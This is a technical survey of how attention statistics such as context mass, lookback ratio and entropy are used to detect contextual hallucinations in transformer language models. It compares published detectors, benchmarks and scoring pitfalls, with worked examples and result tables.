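# Attention entropy, attention mass and transition patterns as signs of hallucination in transformers, and what they leave out

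## Attention weights, unsupported text and how detectors are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Each time the model processes a token, attention assigns a weight to every token so far, and these weights determine how much each token contributes to the result. When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary or an answer, the weights give an indication of which parts of the document the model drew on.

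Models given the right document still add information that is not in it. Many researchers have tried to detect these additions from the attention weights. Most of their detectors reduce the weights to a few statistics: how much weight falls on the document, how widely it spreads, or how it links one token with another. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, argue that these statistics discard the order of the weights along the document, which is useful.

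### How a head produces its weights

The unit that computes attention weights is the attention head. It turns the model's internal representation of each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of each token j up to and including i. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the length d of the lists:

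s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one:

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The share p_ij is the attention weight. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and passes on the sum.

Suppose the context is three tokens, "a rainy season", and the response begins "expect rain". Let d be 4 and the query of "rain" be (1, 2, 0, 1). If the key of "rainy" is (0, 2, 1, 0), the dot product is 4 and the score is 4/2 = 2. Suppose the keys of "a", "season", "expect" and "rain" itself give scores of 0, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of the five scores, in text order, are 1, 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and their sum is 12.48. Dividing each by this sum gives the bottom row of the matrix below. The other rows are invented, but each also sums to one.

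| Current token | a | rainy | season | expect | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rainy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| season | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| expect | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| rain | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The zeros come from the causal mask. A model that generates text from left to right cannot use tokens that do not exist yet, so the mask removes all later tokens before the softmax. The matrix is therefore lower triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is zero.

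A row shows how one token's attention is divided among the tokens in the text. For example, "rain" gives 59 percent of its attention to "rainy". A column shows how much attention a token receives from each token. Columns have no fixed total. The column for "rainy" adds up to 1.89 over the whole text, or 0.79 over just the two response tokens. Some columns have high totals in almost any text because many heads send a large share of their attention to one token, often the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

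A model has many layers, and each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrix of attention weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of this research uses, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. The 13-billion-parameter version has 1,600. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the smaller model computes roughly 500,000 weights per head and 500 million in total, so the weights have to be reduced in some way. This research is limited by its dependence on small open models, since outsiders cannot read the attention weights of the leading proprietary systems.

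### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the best time to visit South America on vacation. The supplied passage says that people travel there all year and that there are rainy and dry seasons to consider, but it names no months. Llama-2-7B-Chat, instructed to answer strictly from the passage, mentioned the rainy season but added the unsupported months "(December to March)".

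The dates may well be right for parts of the continent, but "December" is still a contextual hallucination, meaning content that the supplied context does not support, whether or not it is true. A model that answers a question without a document can also get the facts wrong, but its only source is then its training data, and its answer can only be checked against the world. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, call these two kinds of failure closed-domain and open-domain hallucination, respectively. They point out that open-domain hallucination is hard to pin down because training data is vast and often unpublished. When a context is supplied, a reader can compare the answer with it line by line.

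Whether the source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked a statement as hallucinated if the source did not mention it, even if it might be true, for instance that a restaurant takes credit cards. The dataset has a separate tag for such cases, so that others can apply a softer rule. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) counts a wrong answer as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the context is irrelevant to the question. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination somewhat more narrowly, as cases where the context contains the correct facts but the model fails to use them properly.

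Niu and colleagues divide unsupported text into content that conflicts with the source and content that has no basis in it. They found the baseless kind, which includes "December", far more common, especially in question answering. In one of their examples of conflict, the passage recommends 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, but the response promised the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32. Both wrong numbers appear in the passage, so a model could make this error while attending closely to the context. A detector that looks for neglect of the context is therefore more likely to catch "December" than the ultrasound error.

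### From weights to a detector

Most detectors of this kind start with a finished response. The researcher runs the prompt and response through the model again in a single pass, feeding it the existing tokens instead of letting it choose new ones. This is called teacher forcing. Because of the causal mask, each row of attention weights depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the pass recovers the rows the model computed while generating the response, up to rounding.

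That holds only if the same model writes and rereads the answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) uses small Qwen3 models (open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to check answers that other models wrote. Its statistics therefore describe the small model's attention while reading the answer, not the original model's attention while writing it, though they may work just as well for detection.

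Next, the researcher shrinks each row to one number per head. Chuang and colleagues compute a ratio between attention to the context and attention to the response so far, which gives 1,024 numbers for each token of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi and colleagues compute one number for the weights on the context and another for the weights on the response, which makes 2,048. (There is a small trap in the bookkeeping. Chuang and colleagues assign to a token the weights in force when the model chose it, and those sit in the row of the token before. Volodichev and colleagues use the row of the response token itself.)

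The numbers then go into a probe, a small classifier that researchers train while the language model stays frozen. It is usually a logistic regression. In the version of Chuang and colleagues, with v the list of numbers for a passage of text, the probe estimates

P(supported) = σ(w · v + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the coefficients w, one per head, and the constant b. Qi and colleagues chose a plain linear probe so that differences in performance would reflect the statistics and not the power of the classifier.

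Training can give any head a positive or a negative coefficient, so a probe can succeed with a statistic that rises on hallucinated tokens in some heads and falls in others. A good score therefore shows that the statistic carries information about whether text is supported, but not that hallucinated tokens have, say, more scattered attention in general.

Finally, researchers have to choose the unit of text to score. Qi and colleagues score single tokens and also windows of eight tokens, averaging the tokens' numbers within each window. Chuang and colleagues score spans. In their easier setting, the annotation supplies the boundaries, so each span is either wholly hallucinated or wholly supported. In the harder one, they cut the text into chunks of eight tokens and count a chunk as hallucinated if any part of it is. On question answering, their detector's AUROC (a ranking score in which 50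 percent is chance) was 91.2 percent with given boundaries and 87.1 percent with chunks. Volodichev and colleagues give each whole answer a single verdict, based on summaries of each statistic over the answer, such as its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

### Three benchmarks and their labels

RAGTruth, the corpus of Niu and colleagues, has the most fine-grained labels. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. The corpus contains 17,790 responses, six for each of 2,965 prompts, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The tasks are question answering, news summarization and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. Two annotators read every response and marked the exact words that lacked support. Their agreement was 91.8 percent on whether a response contained a hallucination,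 but only 78.8 percent at the span level, which measures where hallucinations begin and end. Responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. Because people disagree about these boundaries, no token-level detector can be expected to match the labels perfectly.

HalluRAG, a dataset from Ridder and Schilling, labels hallucinations by sentence. Its questions concern facts that entered Wikipedia after February 22, 2024, too late for the tested models to answer correctly from memory. Each question appears in two prompts, one with the relevant passage and one with an unrelated passage that makes it unanswerable. GPT-4o assigned the labels, which matched human labels on 97.8 percent of 274 sentences. Although the labels cover whole sentences, Qi and colleagues report token-level results on HalluRAG, so they must count every word of a flagged sentence as hallucinated, including words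 like "the". The unanswerable prompts are another problem because a probe might learn to recognise irrelevant passages instead of unsupported sentences. *LUMINA* (2025), a later detection paper, uses only the answerable prompts.

HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues built to test their own detector, has one label per answer. It contains about 15,000 combinations of context, question and answer from six older datasets. Four of these had no unfaithful answers, so the team had GPT-4o alter correct answers just enough to contradict the context. Experts who checked 200 examples agreed with 94 percent of the labels. However, the altered answers are deliberately created hallucinations rather than errors a model made while answering. In part of the benchmark, the label can also be predicted from the answer's wording alone.

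### Scoring when few tokens are wrong

The share of hallucinated items depends heavily on whether one counts responses or tokens. In RAGTruth, 43.1 percent of responses contain at least one hallucination, but Qi and colleagues put the share of hallucinated tokens at 5.3 percent for summaries, 7.7 percent for data-to-text writing and 10.5 percent for question answering. For HalluRAG, they put it at 15.3 percent. The share affects the two usual scores very differently.

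AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random hallucinated item than to a random supported one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, and its value does not change with the proportion of hallucinated items.

F1 does need a threshold. It combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags):

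F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 53 of 1,000 summary tokens are hallucinated, and a detector flags 42 of them along with 95 of the 947 supported tokens. Its recall is 0.79, but its precision is only 42/137, or 0.31, and its F1 is 0.44. On a set with equal numbers of hallucinated and supported tokens, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give an F1 of 0.84. The AUROC of these flags is 0.85 in both cases (counting ties as half), so a detector can have an AUROC this high even when about two of every three flags are false alarms.

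The F1 values that Qi and colleagues report also need caution, because they look like averages over the two classes, hallucinated and supported. On the summaries of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of their baselines has an AUROC of 0.499, which is chance level, but an F1 of 0.507. Only 5.3 percent of tokens are hallucinated, so random flagging can reach an F1 of at most about 0.10 on the hallucinated class. If the reported F1 is an average over both classes, a detector that flags nothing gets about 0.49, and the scores of 0.53 and 0.59 are only slightly above that. Their AUROC values, which they treat as primary, are safer to rely on.

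Scores for different units of text are not comparable either. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in RAGTruth, its F1 was 63.4 percent for identifying which responses contained hallucinations and 28.3 percent for locating the exact characters. A Llama-2-13B model they had trained for the task scored 78.7 percent on whole responses and 52.7 percent on characters.

### Three assumptions about supported text

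Attention-based detectors rely on assumptions about how attention behaves when the context supports a token, and Qi and colleagues compare three of them. The attention mass assumption is that supported tokens draw on the context, so a large share of their attention falls there. The attention certainty assumption is that a supported token's attention is concentrated in a few places, so its entropy, a measure of spread, is low. Qi and colleagues add a coherence assumption, which is that attention varies smoothly from one context token to the next when a token is supported and jaggedly when it is hallucinated. Their travel example fits this assumption, since the weights for "December" have sharper peaks and more abrupt changes than those for "rainy". However, the example covers only one pair of tokens from one answer, and computing attention from queries and keys doesn't guarantee that any of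 the three assumptions holds.

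## Attention mass: how much the model attends to the supplied text

The simplest statistic to take from a row of attention weights is the total that falls on the context. In the notation above, the context mass for token t is

M_t = Σ p_tj, summed over all context tokens j

In the small matrix above, the row for "rain" has weights of 0.08, 0.59 and 0.22 on the three context tokens. These add up to a context mass of 0.89, and the remaining 0.11 is split between the two response tokens.

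Chuang and colleagues, whose Lookback Lens began this line of work in 2024, compare averages instead of totals. With N context tokens, R response tokens so far, and masses M on the context and m on the response, the lookback ratio is

LR = (M/N) / (M/N + m/R)

For "rain", this ratio is 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.055), or 0.84. A value above 0.5 means the average context token gets more attention than the average response token.

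Later papers use the term "lookback ratio" loosely. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) defines it as the share of attention on all earlier tokens, which does not separate context from response. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) splits attention over four segments (system prompt, query, the marker that starts the response, and earlier response tokens) and normalises the four values to sum to one.

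### Lookback Lens

The detector is based on the idea that a model hallucinates when it attends too much to its own output and too little to the source. To test this, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail news articles and answer 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, the relevant one in the middle. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans and found none in 49.6 percent of the summaries and 67.8 percent of the answers. Human raters agreed with its labels on 97 percent of 70 summaries and 94 percent of 50 answers.

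They chose not to use HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated examples and humans annotated the clean ones. A classifier trained on it could learn to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about hallucination.

For each span, they averaged each of the 1,024 ratios over the span's tokens and fed the averages to a logistic regression. They compared this with classifiers trained on hidden states (the internal representation of a token at a given layer) and with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The table gives AUROC for the setting where span boundaries are given ("spans") and for the harder setting that uses eight-token chunks ("windows").

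| Detector | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

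The entailment model, trained on about 731,000 examples, scored 0.766 on summary spans and 0.586 on question-answering spans. On windows, it scored 0.571 and 0.618.

On spans, the lookback ratios and the hidden states perform about equally well. In windows, the hidden states score about ten points higher on the task used for training but seven or eight points lower on the other task. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

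The same-task window scores may be too high for both. The windows overlap, so if the two-fold validation divided the data by window rather than by response, the test half would contain near-copies of the training data. In another experiment, a detector for Llama-2-13B-Chat trained on one set of Natural Questions items and tested on another reached 0.933 on spans but only 0.637 on windows. The 13B model was processing text generated by the 7B model, which may also have hurt performance. For a detector that has to work on new text without given boundaries, about 0.65 is probably a fairer expectation than 0.87.

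The coefficients only partly fit the original idea, because more attention to the context goes with supported text in some heads but with hallucination in others. On summary spans, the question-trained detector scored 0.754 using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 0.744 using the 100 most negative, and 0.828 using the 100 with the largest coefficients in absolute value. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads ground the text in the source, while the negative heads keep the response consistent with itself.

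Which heads matter also depends on the model. To reuse the 7B detector on the 13B model, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that reconstructs the 7B model's 1,024 ratios from the 13B model's 1,600. This gave 0.806 on question-answering spans, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself. Heads in the same position do not correspond across model families. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) correlated the ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B head by head, using 104 hallucinated words that appear in both models' responses. The average correlation was 0.07. When they trained Lookback Lens on five models and tested it on a sixth, it averaged 0.515, or 0.571 after they tried to match the heads.

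The detector can also steer generation. In guided decoding, the model samples eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model continues from the highest-scoring one. With a detector trained only on CNN/Daily Mail, this raised the share of fully supported summaries on XSum, another news dataset, from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. Guidance from the entailment model did about as well, at 59.0 percent, but guidance from hidden states did not help. On Natural Questions, guided decoding raised accuracy from 71.2 to 74.2 percent. Hidden-state guidance reached 73.0 to 73.9 percent, so most of the gain on this dataset did not depend on the lookback ratio. The method cannot help when all eight candidates are wrong, and sampling them takes extra time.

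### The effect of answer length

The lookback ratio changes with the length of the response even when the head's split of attention between context and response stays the same. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a context of 400 tokens and 0.2 to the response. Each context token gets 0.002 on average. When the response has 10 tokens, each response token gets 0.02 on average, and the ratio is 0.002/0.022, or about 0.09. When the response has 100 tokens, each gets 0.002, and the ratio is 0.5.

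A drawback of context mass is that it shrinks as the response grows, even if a head always spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The lookback ratio of such a head stays at 0.5.

| Response tokens so far | Lookback ratio if the masses stay at 0.8 and 0.2 | Context mass if attention is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

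Real heads fall somewhere between these cases. A head with a strong attention sink at the start of the prompt is close to the first case, because the sink counts as context and keeps its large share of the attention however long the response gets.

In a long answer, many heads will seem to attend more to the supplied text as the answer goes on, whether or not that text supports the later sentences. A threshold on the ratio that works for short answers will therefore not work for long ones. A logistic regression given 1,024 ratios that change with position at different rates can also estimate roughly how far into the response a token is, and position or length alone may predict hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. Some of Lookback Lens's AUROC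 may come from this effect, and a baseline using only a token's position would show how much.

A detector that had learned to flag late tokens would be fragile, because hallucinations can shift to earlier in the response. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found this shift in models that describe images, both when the image was cropped and when the prompt included two descriptive sentences and asked for other details.

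Guided decoding largely avoids the problem, since all eight candidates start at the same position and have the same length.

Long inputs also seem to make Lookback Lens less accurate. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it had the lowest F1 of the methods compared and did worst on the tasks with longer contexts. It had learned to label nearly everything as supported, partly because hallucinated tokens are rare. Its scores could still rank hallucinated tokens above supported ones despite the low F1.

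### Counting only the passage

Lookback Lens treats the whole prompt as context, including the system prompt and the question. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) counts only the passage. Its main statistic is the sum of a head's weights over the passage tokens, which is the context mass defined above. Because this sum tends to fall as the response grows, *AggTruth* adds a feature, the passage's share of all tokens so far, so that the classifier can correct for length.

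Matys and colleagues also try statistics that compare heads within a layer. One is the average cosine similarity between a head's weights on the passage and those of the other heads. Another is the Jensen-Shannon distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between a head's weights and the layer average. The Jensen-Shannon distance did best on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but they recommend the sum as the default because it is the fastest to compute and the most stable across models.

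The tests use eight-token windows and labels from GPT-4o. A human expert's labels on 75 samples agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, which is good but far from perfect. Unlike those of Chuang and colleagues, these tests use different datasets for training and testing, even within the same task. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Lookback Lens retrained on the same prompts. HotPotQA, like Natural Questions, is a question-answering dataset.

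| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratio | Passage sum, all heads | Passage sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Natural Questions | XSum | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HotPotQA | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

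The clearest difference is in the last two rows, where a lookback detector trained on summaries is close to useless on questions but the passage sum still works. Matys and colleagues suspect that counting the system prompt and the question makes the ratio sensitive to changes in the prompt. Length drift could be another cause, and the comparison cannot separate the two because only the passage sum is corrected for length.

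The scores in the last column depend on which attention heads are kept. Matys and colleagues try several selection rules, such as keeping the heads that correlate most strongly with the labels, or adding a column of random numbers and keeping only the heads with larger coefficients than that column. For the question-trained detector, keeping 48 percent of the heads raised the XSum score from 0.582 to 0.670. But they chose which rule to report using results on these same test sets, so the gain is probably overstated. Without selection, the sum does worse than the lookback ratio on two of the three tests for question-trained detectors. Selection hardly changes the scores of the summary-trained detectors.

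Matys and colleagues also checked the direction of the effect and found that, for most datasets and models, heads gave the passage significantly more attention on average in supported windows than in hallucinated ones. In some datasets this was true of almost every head. This supports the attention mass assumption better than a probe's AUROC does, because the AUROC does not depend on direction. The difference could still partly reflect position, since passage mass falls over the course of a response and hallucinations may be more common later.

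### What the model reads against what it remembers

Low context mass is only indirect evidence that a model is relying on memory. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure the influence of the supplied text and the influence of memory separately.

Sun and colleagues' external context score uses copying heads, which tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. They identify these heads from the model's parameters. For each response token, they take the 10 percent of context tokens that a copying head attends to most, average those tokens' final-layer hidden states, and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the response token's hidden state. A high score means the model is writing something close in meaning to what the head is attending to.

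This score uses attention only to select the tokens to compare, so it discards attention mass. The top tenth of context tokens counts equally for a head that gives the context 1 percent of its attention and a head that gives it 90 percent.

The second score concerns the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which many researchers regard as the place where a model stores facts from training. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state before and after such a layer into next-token probabilities, and measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. A large divergence means that the layer changed the prediction a lot, and they take this as a sign that it added stored knowledge. The hallucination score of a token is then

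H = α × (sum of knowledge scores over selected layers) − β × (sum of context scores over selected heads)

and the score of a response is the average over its tokens. A second version works on chunks. It uses attention to pair each chunk of the response with a chunk of the context, and a separate embedding model to compare their meanings.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. These heads are not fully independent evidence, because every head's score uses the same hidden state for the response token. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated responses.

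The better version of ReDeEP detected hallucinated responses in RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.746 on Llama-2-7B, 0.824 on Llama-2-13B and 0.752 on Llama-3-8B. The best competing method on each model scored 0.729, 0.809 and 0.709, but the comparison did not include Lookback Lens. Most of the performance comes from the context score. In the token version on Llama-2-7B, the context score alone gave 0.723, the knowledge score alone 0.695 and the two together 0.733. The numbers of heads and layers were tuned for each model and dataset, and they varied a lot. On RAGTruth, the token version used one head and ten layers for Llama-2-7B, but three heads and thirty layers for Llama-3-8B.

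### Which hallucinations mass can help with

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, ask whether attention helps detect some kinds of hallucination more than others. They call a hallucination intrinsic when the output contradicts the input or goes beyond it, which is close to what this reference calls contextual hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the model's training data does not support, such as a biography of a person who never existed.

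They adapt a method called RAUQ, which needs no training labels. RAUQ gives each token a confidence c_t that mixes the model's probability for the token, p_t, with the confidence of the previous token:

c_t = α p_t + (1 − α) a_t c_(t−1)

In the original method, a_t is the attention to the preceding token. Hajji and colleagues replace it with the average attention over all input tokens, so that low attention to the input reduces confidence. They tested this on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

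Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was the best method on extrinsic hallucinations. A model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different one each time. It did poorly on intrinsic hallucinations, because a model that misreads a passage or goes beyond it tends to do so the same way each time. The attention-based variants did best on intrinsic hallucinations. For Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, averaging over the input gave an AUROC of 0.722, against 0.469 for semantic entropy.

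Attention to the input probably isn't responsible, though. The original RAUQ, which ignores attention to the input, scored 0.709 on that test. Averaging attention over all previous tokens, including the response, also gave 0.722, and Hajji and colleagues attribute the match to how small the averages are. With several hundred input tokens, a_t is at most a few thousandths, so the second term is nearly zero and c_t is close to α p_t. The score should then behave much like perplexity, which is based on token probabilities alone, yet perplexity scored only 0.504. Answer length might explain the gap. If the recursion starts from the plain probability of the first token, every later token adds an extra penalty of −log α, so the average penalty is larger for longer answers. Hajji and colleagues also tuned α on the benchmarks they report.

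The study supports the view that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations need different detectors, but it is weaker evidence that context mass is the right detector for intrinsic ones.

### Attending to the text and still getting it wrong

Even a perfect measure of context mass would miss an error like the ultrasound one if the model attended to the passage and misread it. To estimate how common such misreadings are, Sun and colleagues took hallucinated RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, found the part of the document that received the most attention during each hallucinated span, and asked GPT-4o whether that part was relevant to the error. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5 percent of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually finds the right information and loses it later in the computation. The test is rough, since it relies on one model's judgment of one part of the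 document per error, and heavy attention to that part does not prove that the model used it. But if the figure is roughly right, neglect of the source explains only a minority of these errors.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues give an example of such an error. The source lists a restaurant as closed on Monday and open until 21:00 or 22:00 on other days. Llama-2-7B wrote that it opens "Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00", and Mistral-7B made a similar mistake. In one of Llama's heads, the lookback ratio for "Sunday" was close to its maximum, so that head attended almost entirely to the prompt as the model produced a hallucinated word.

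Output probabilities also suggest that models often get close to the right answer. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), when models answered a question wrongly despite having the right passage, the correct token was usually among the ten most probable. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) found that cases where models overrode the supplied evidence were four to seven times as common as cases where the evidence was missing. Neither result shows where attention went. Context mass could reveal the error if the model ignores the passage, but it may look normal if the model attends to the passage and still answers from memory.

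A model can also attend to the wrong part of the context. In the Natural Questions setup of Chuang and colleagues, two of the three documents are irrelevant. A head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the relevant document and 0.1 on the other two combined has the same context mass and lookback ratio as a head that does the reverse.

Sometimes the supplied passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages with a false answer planted in them. The models answered 2,350 questions, repeating the planted answer in 59.6 percent of them and giving the correct one from memory in only 4.3 percent. The context supports the planted answers, so a detector based on context mass has no basis for flagging them.

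## Attention entropy and other measures of concentration

A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on one sentence of the document has the same context mass as a head that spreads 0.8 over every word. Entropy and related measures distinguish the two heads. Detectors that use these measures usually assume that attention is more concentrated for supported tokens, which is called the attention certainty assumption.

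### How to measure concentration

Take a row with weights p_1 to p_n on the n tokens visible at that point. Its Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention and ln n when every token gets an equal share. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base 2 the bit.) Several other measures are in use:

- normalised entropy, H / ln n, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the length of the text
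- divergence from uniform attention, ln n − H, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the row and a perfectly even one
- effective support, 1 / Σ p_j², roughly the number of tokens that share the attention
- maximum weight, the largest p_j
- variance of the weights, (Σ p_j² − 1/n) / n

Suppose eight tokens are visible. In a flat row, each token gets an attention weight of 0.125. In a peaked row, the fourth token, which holds the evidence, gets 0.72 and the other seven get 0.04 each. In a third row, the 0.72 goes to the first token, a start marker that acts as an attention sink.

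| Measure | Flat row | Peak on the evidence | Peak on the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 2.08 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Effective support | 8.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Maximum weight | 0.125 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Normalised entropy without the first token | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

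The last two rows contain the same weights in different positions, so the first six measures give both the same values. The head with the sink singles out no evidence, yet its scores suggest just as much certainty. If the sink's share grew to 0.90, entropy would drop to 0.52 nats, suggesting even more certainty. Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights reveals the difference between the rows. But this works only if the researcher knows where the sinks are, and some heads use punctuation marks as sinks.

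For a fixed number of visible tokens, these measures are partly redundant. Entropy, normalised entropy and divergence always rank rows consistently with one another, and so do variance and effective support. But the measures respond differently to changes in length. If a head always splits its attention evenly over ten tokens, its entropy stays at 2.30 nats as the visible text grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens, but its divergence from uniform doubles from 2.30 to 4.61 and its normalised entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If a head instead spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, its entropy rises from 4.61 to 6.91 while the other two measures stay constant. No measure removes the effect of length in every head, so a probe on these features can learn length, much as it can with the lookback ratio.

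### From summarisation models to language models

In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) combined attention weights with a different kind of entropy to detect hallucinations in summaries. They studied BART, a summarisation model in which an encoder reads the article, a decoder writes the summary, and cross-attention connects the two. They linked a summary token to the article if the same token was among the four article tokens with the most cross-attention. Using only the largest weight would have failed because it often fell on the start token.

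For summary tokens with no link to the article, they computed the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, on the theory that the model is unsure about the first word of a phrase it invents. They combined this entropy with the share of each sentence that had links to the article. On 150 summary sentences in which 14.2 percent of the words were hallucinated, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.733 without training labels. They also tried a score from the encoder's self-attention, meant to catch summaries that join unrelated parts of the article, but it did barely better than flagging every word, and they dropped it.

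This design uses attention to trace where a word came from and the output probabilities to measure how uncertain the model was. Later detectors for language models are meant to estimate uncertainty from the attention weights as well.

### Entropy as a detector of unsupported text

Matys and colleagues, who recommend the plain sum of attention over the passage, also tested an entropy variant. It adds up −a log₂ a over the passage tokens, where a is the raw attention weight. They did not rescale the weights to sum to one, because that would discard how much attention the passage gets. The score therefore depends on both the amount of attention and how it is spread, so heads that behave very differently can score almost the same. A head that gives the passage 0.2 of its attention, spread evenly over 100 tokens, scores 1.79 bits, while a head that gives it 0.8, split evenly over four tokens,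 scores 1.86.

The entropy variant also did slightly worse than the sum. Matys and colleagues report each method's average shortfall from the best AUROC any method in their experiments reached on the same tests. Over four models and two training tasks, the shortfall averages 4.8 percent for entropy and 4.2 percent for the sum, and entropy beat the sum in three of the eight cases. Entropy did best on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a detector trained on summaries. On Llama-3.1-8B with a detector trained on questions, it scored 0.632 on CNN/Daily Mail, against 0.700 for the sum. For both methods, the choice of heads relied on these same tests, so small differences mean little.

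Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, use entropy alongside another statistic, and they look at columns as well as rows. (This is an earlier version of the study that found Lookback Lens labelling nearly everything as supported.) They compute three numbers per head for each response token:

- average incoming attention, which is how much attention the token gets from itself and later tokens
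- incoming entropy, which is how evenly that attention is distributed over the tokens it comes from
- outgoing entropy, which is the normalised entropy of the token's own row

Incoming attention needs a correction because early rows divide their attention among fewer tokens, so each token gets more. The correction multiplies each weight by the number of tokens visible in its row, which makes an even share equal to 1. In the five-token "rainy season" matrix, the column for "rainy" holds 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.59 in rows two to five. Multiplying these by 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 1.20, 1.50, 0.80 and 2.95, so "rainy" gets on average about 1.61 times an even share.

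These features cover only attention among the response tokens, so none directly measures attention to the supplied document. Ogasa and Arase think this explains why the method works better than Lookback Lens on long documents.

They trained a small transformer on the features, with a final layer that encourages neighbouring tokens to get the same label, and tested it on RAGTruth. The table gives token-level F1 in percent when Llama-3-8B-Instruct rereads the responses. The first two rows use attention weights scaled by the size of the vector that each token contributes.

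| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming attention only | 45.9 | 54.0 | 40.9 |
| Incoming attention and both entropies | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
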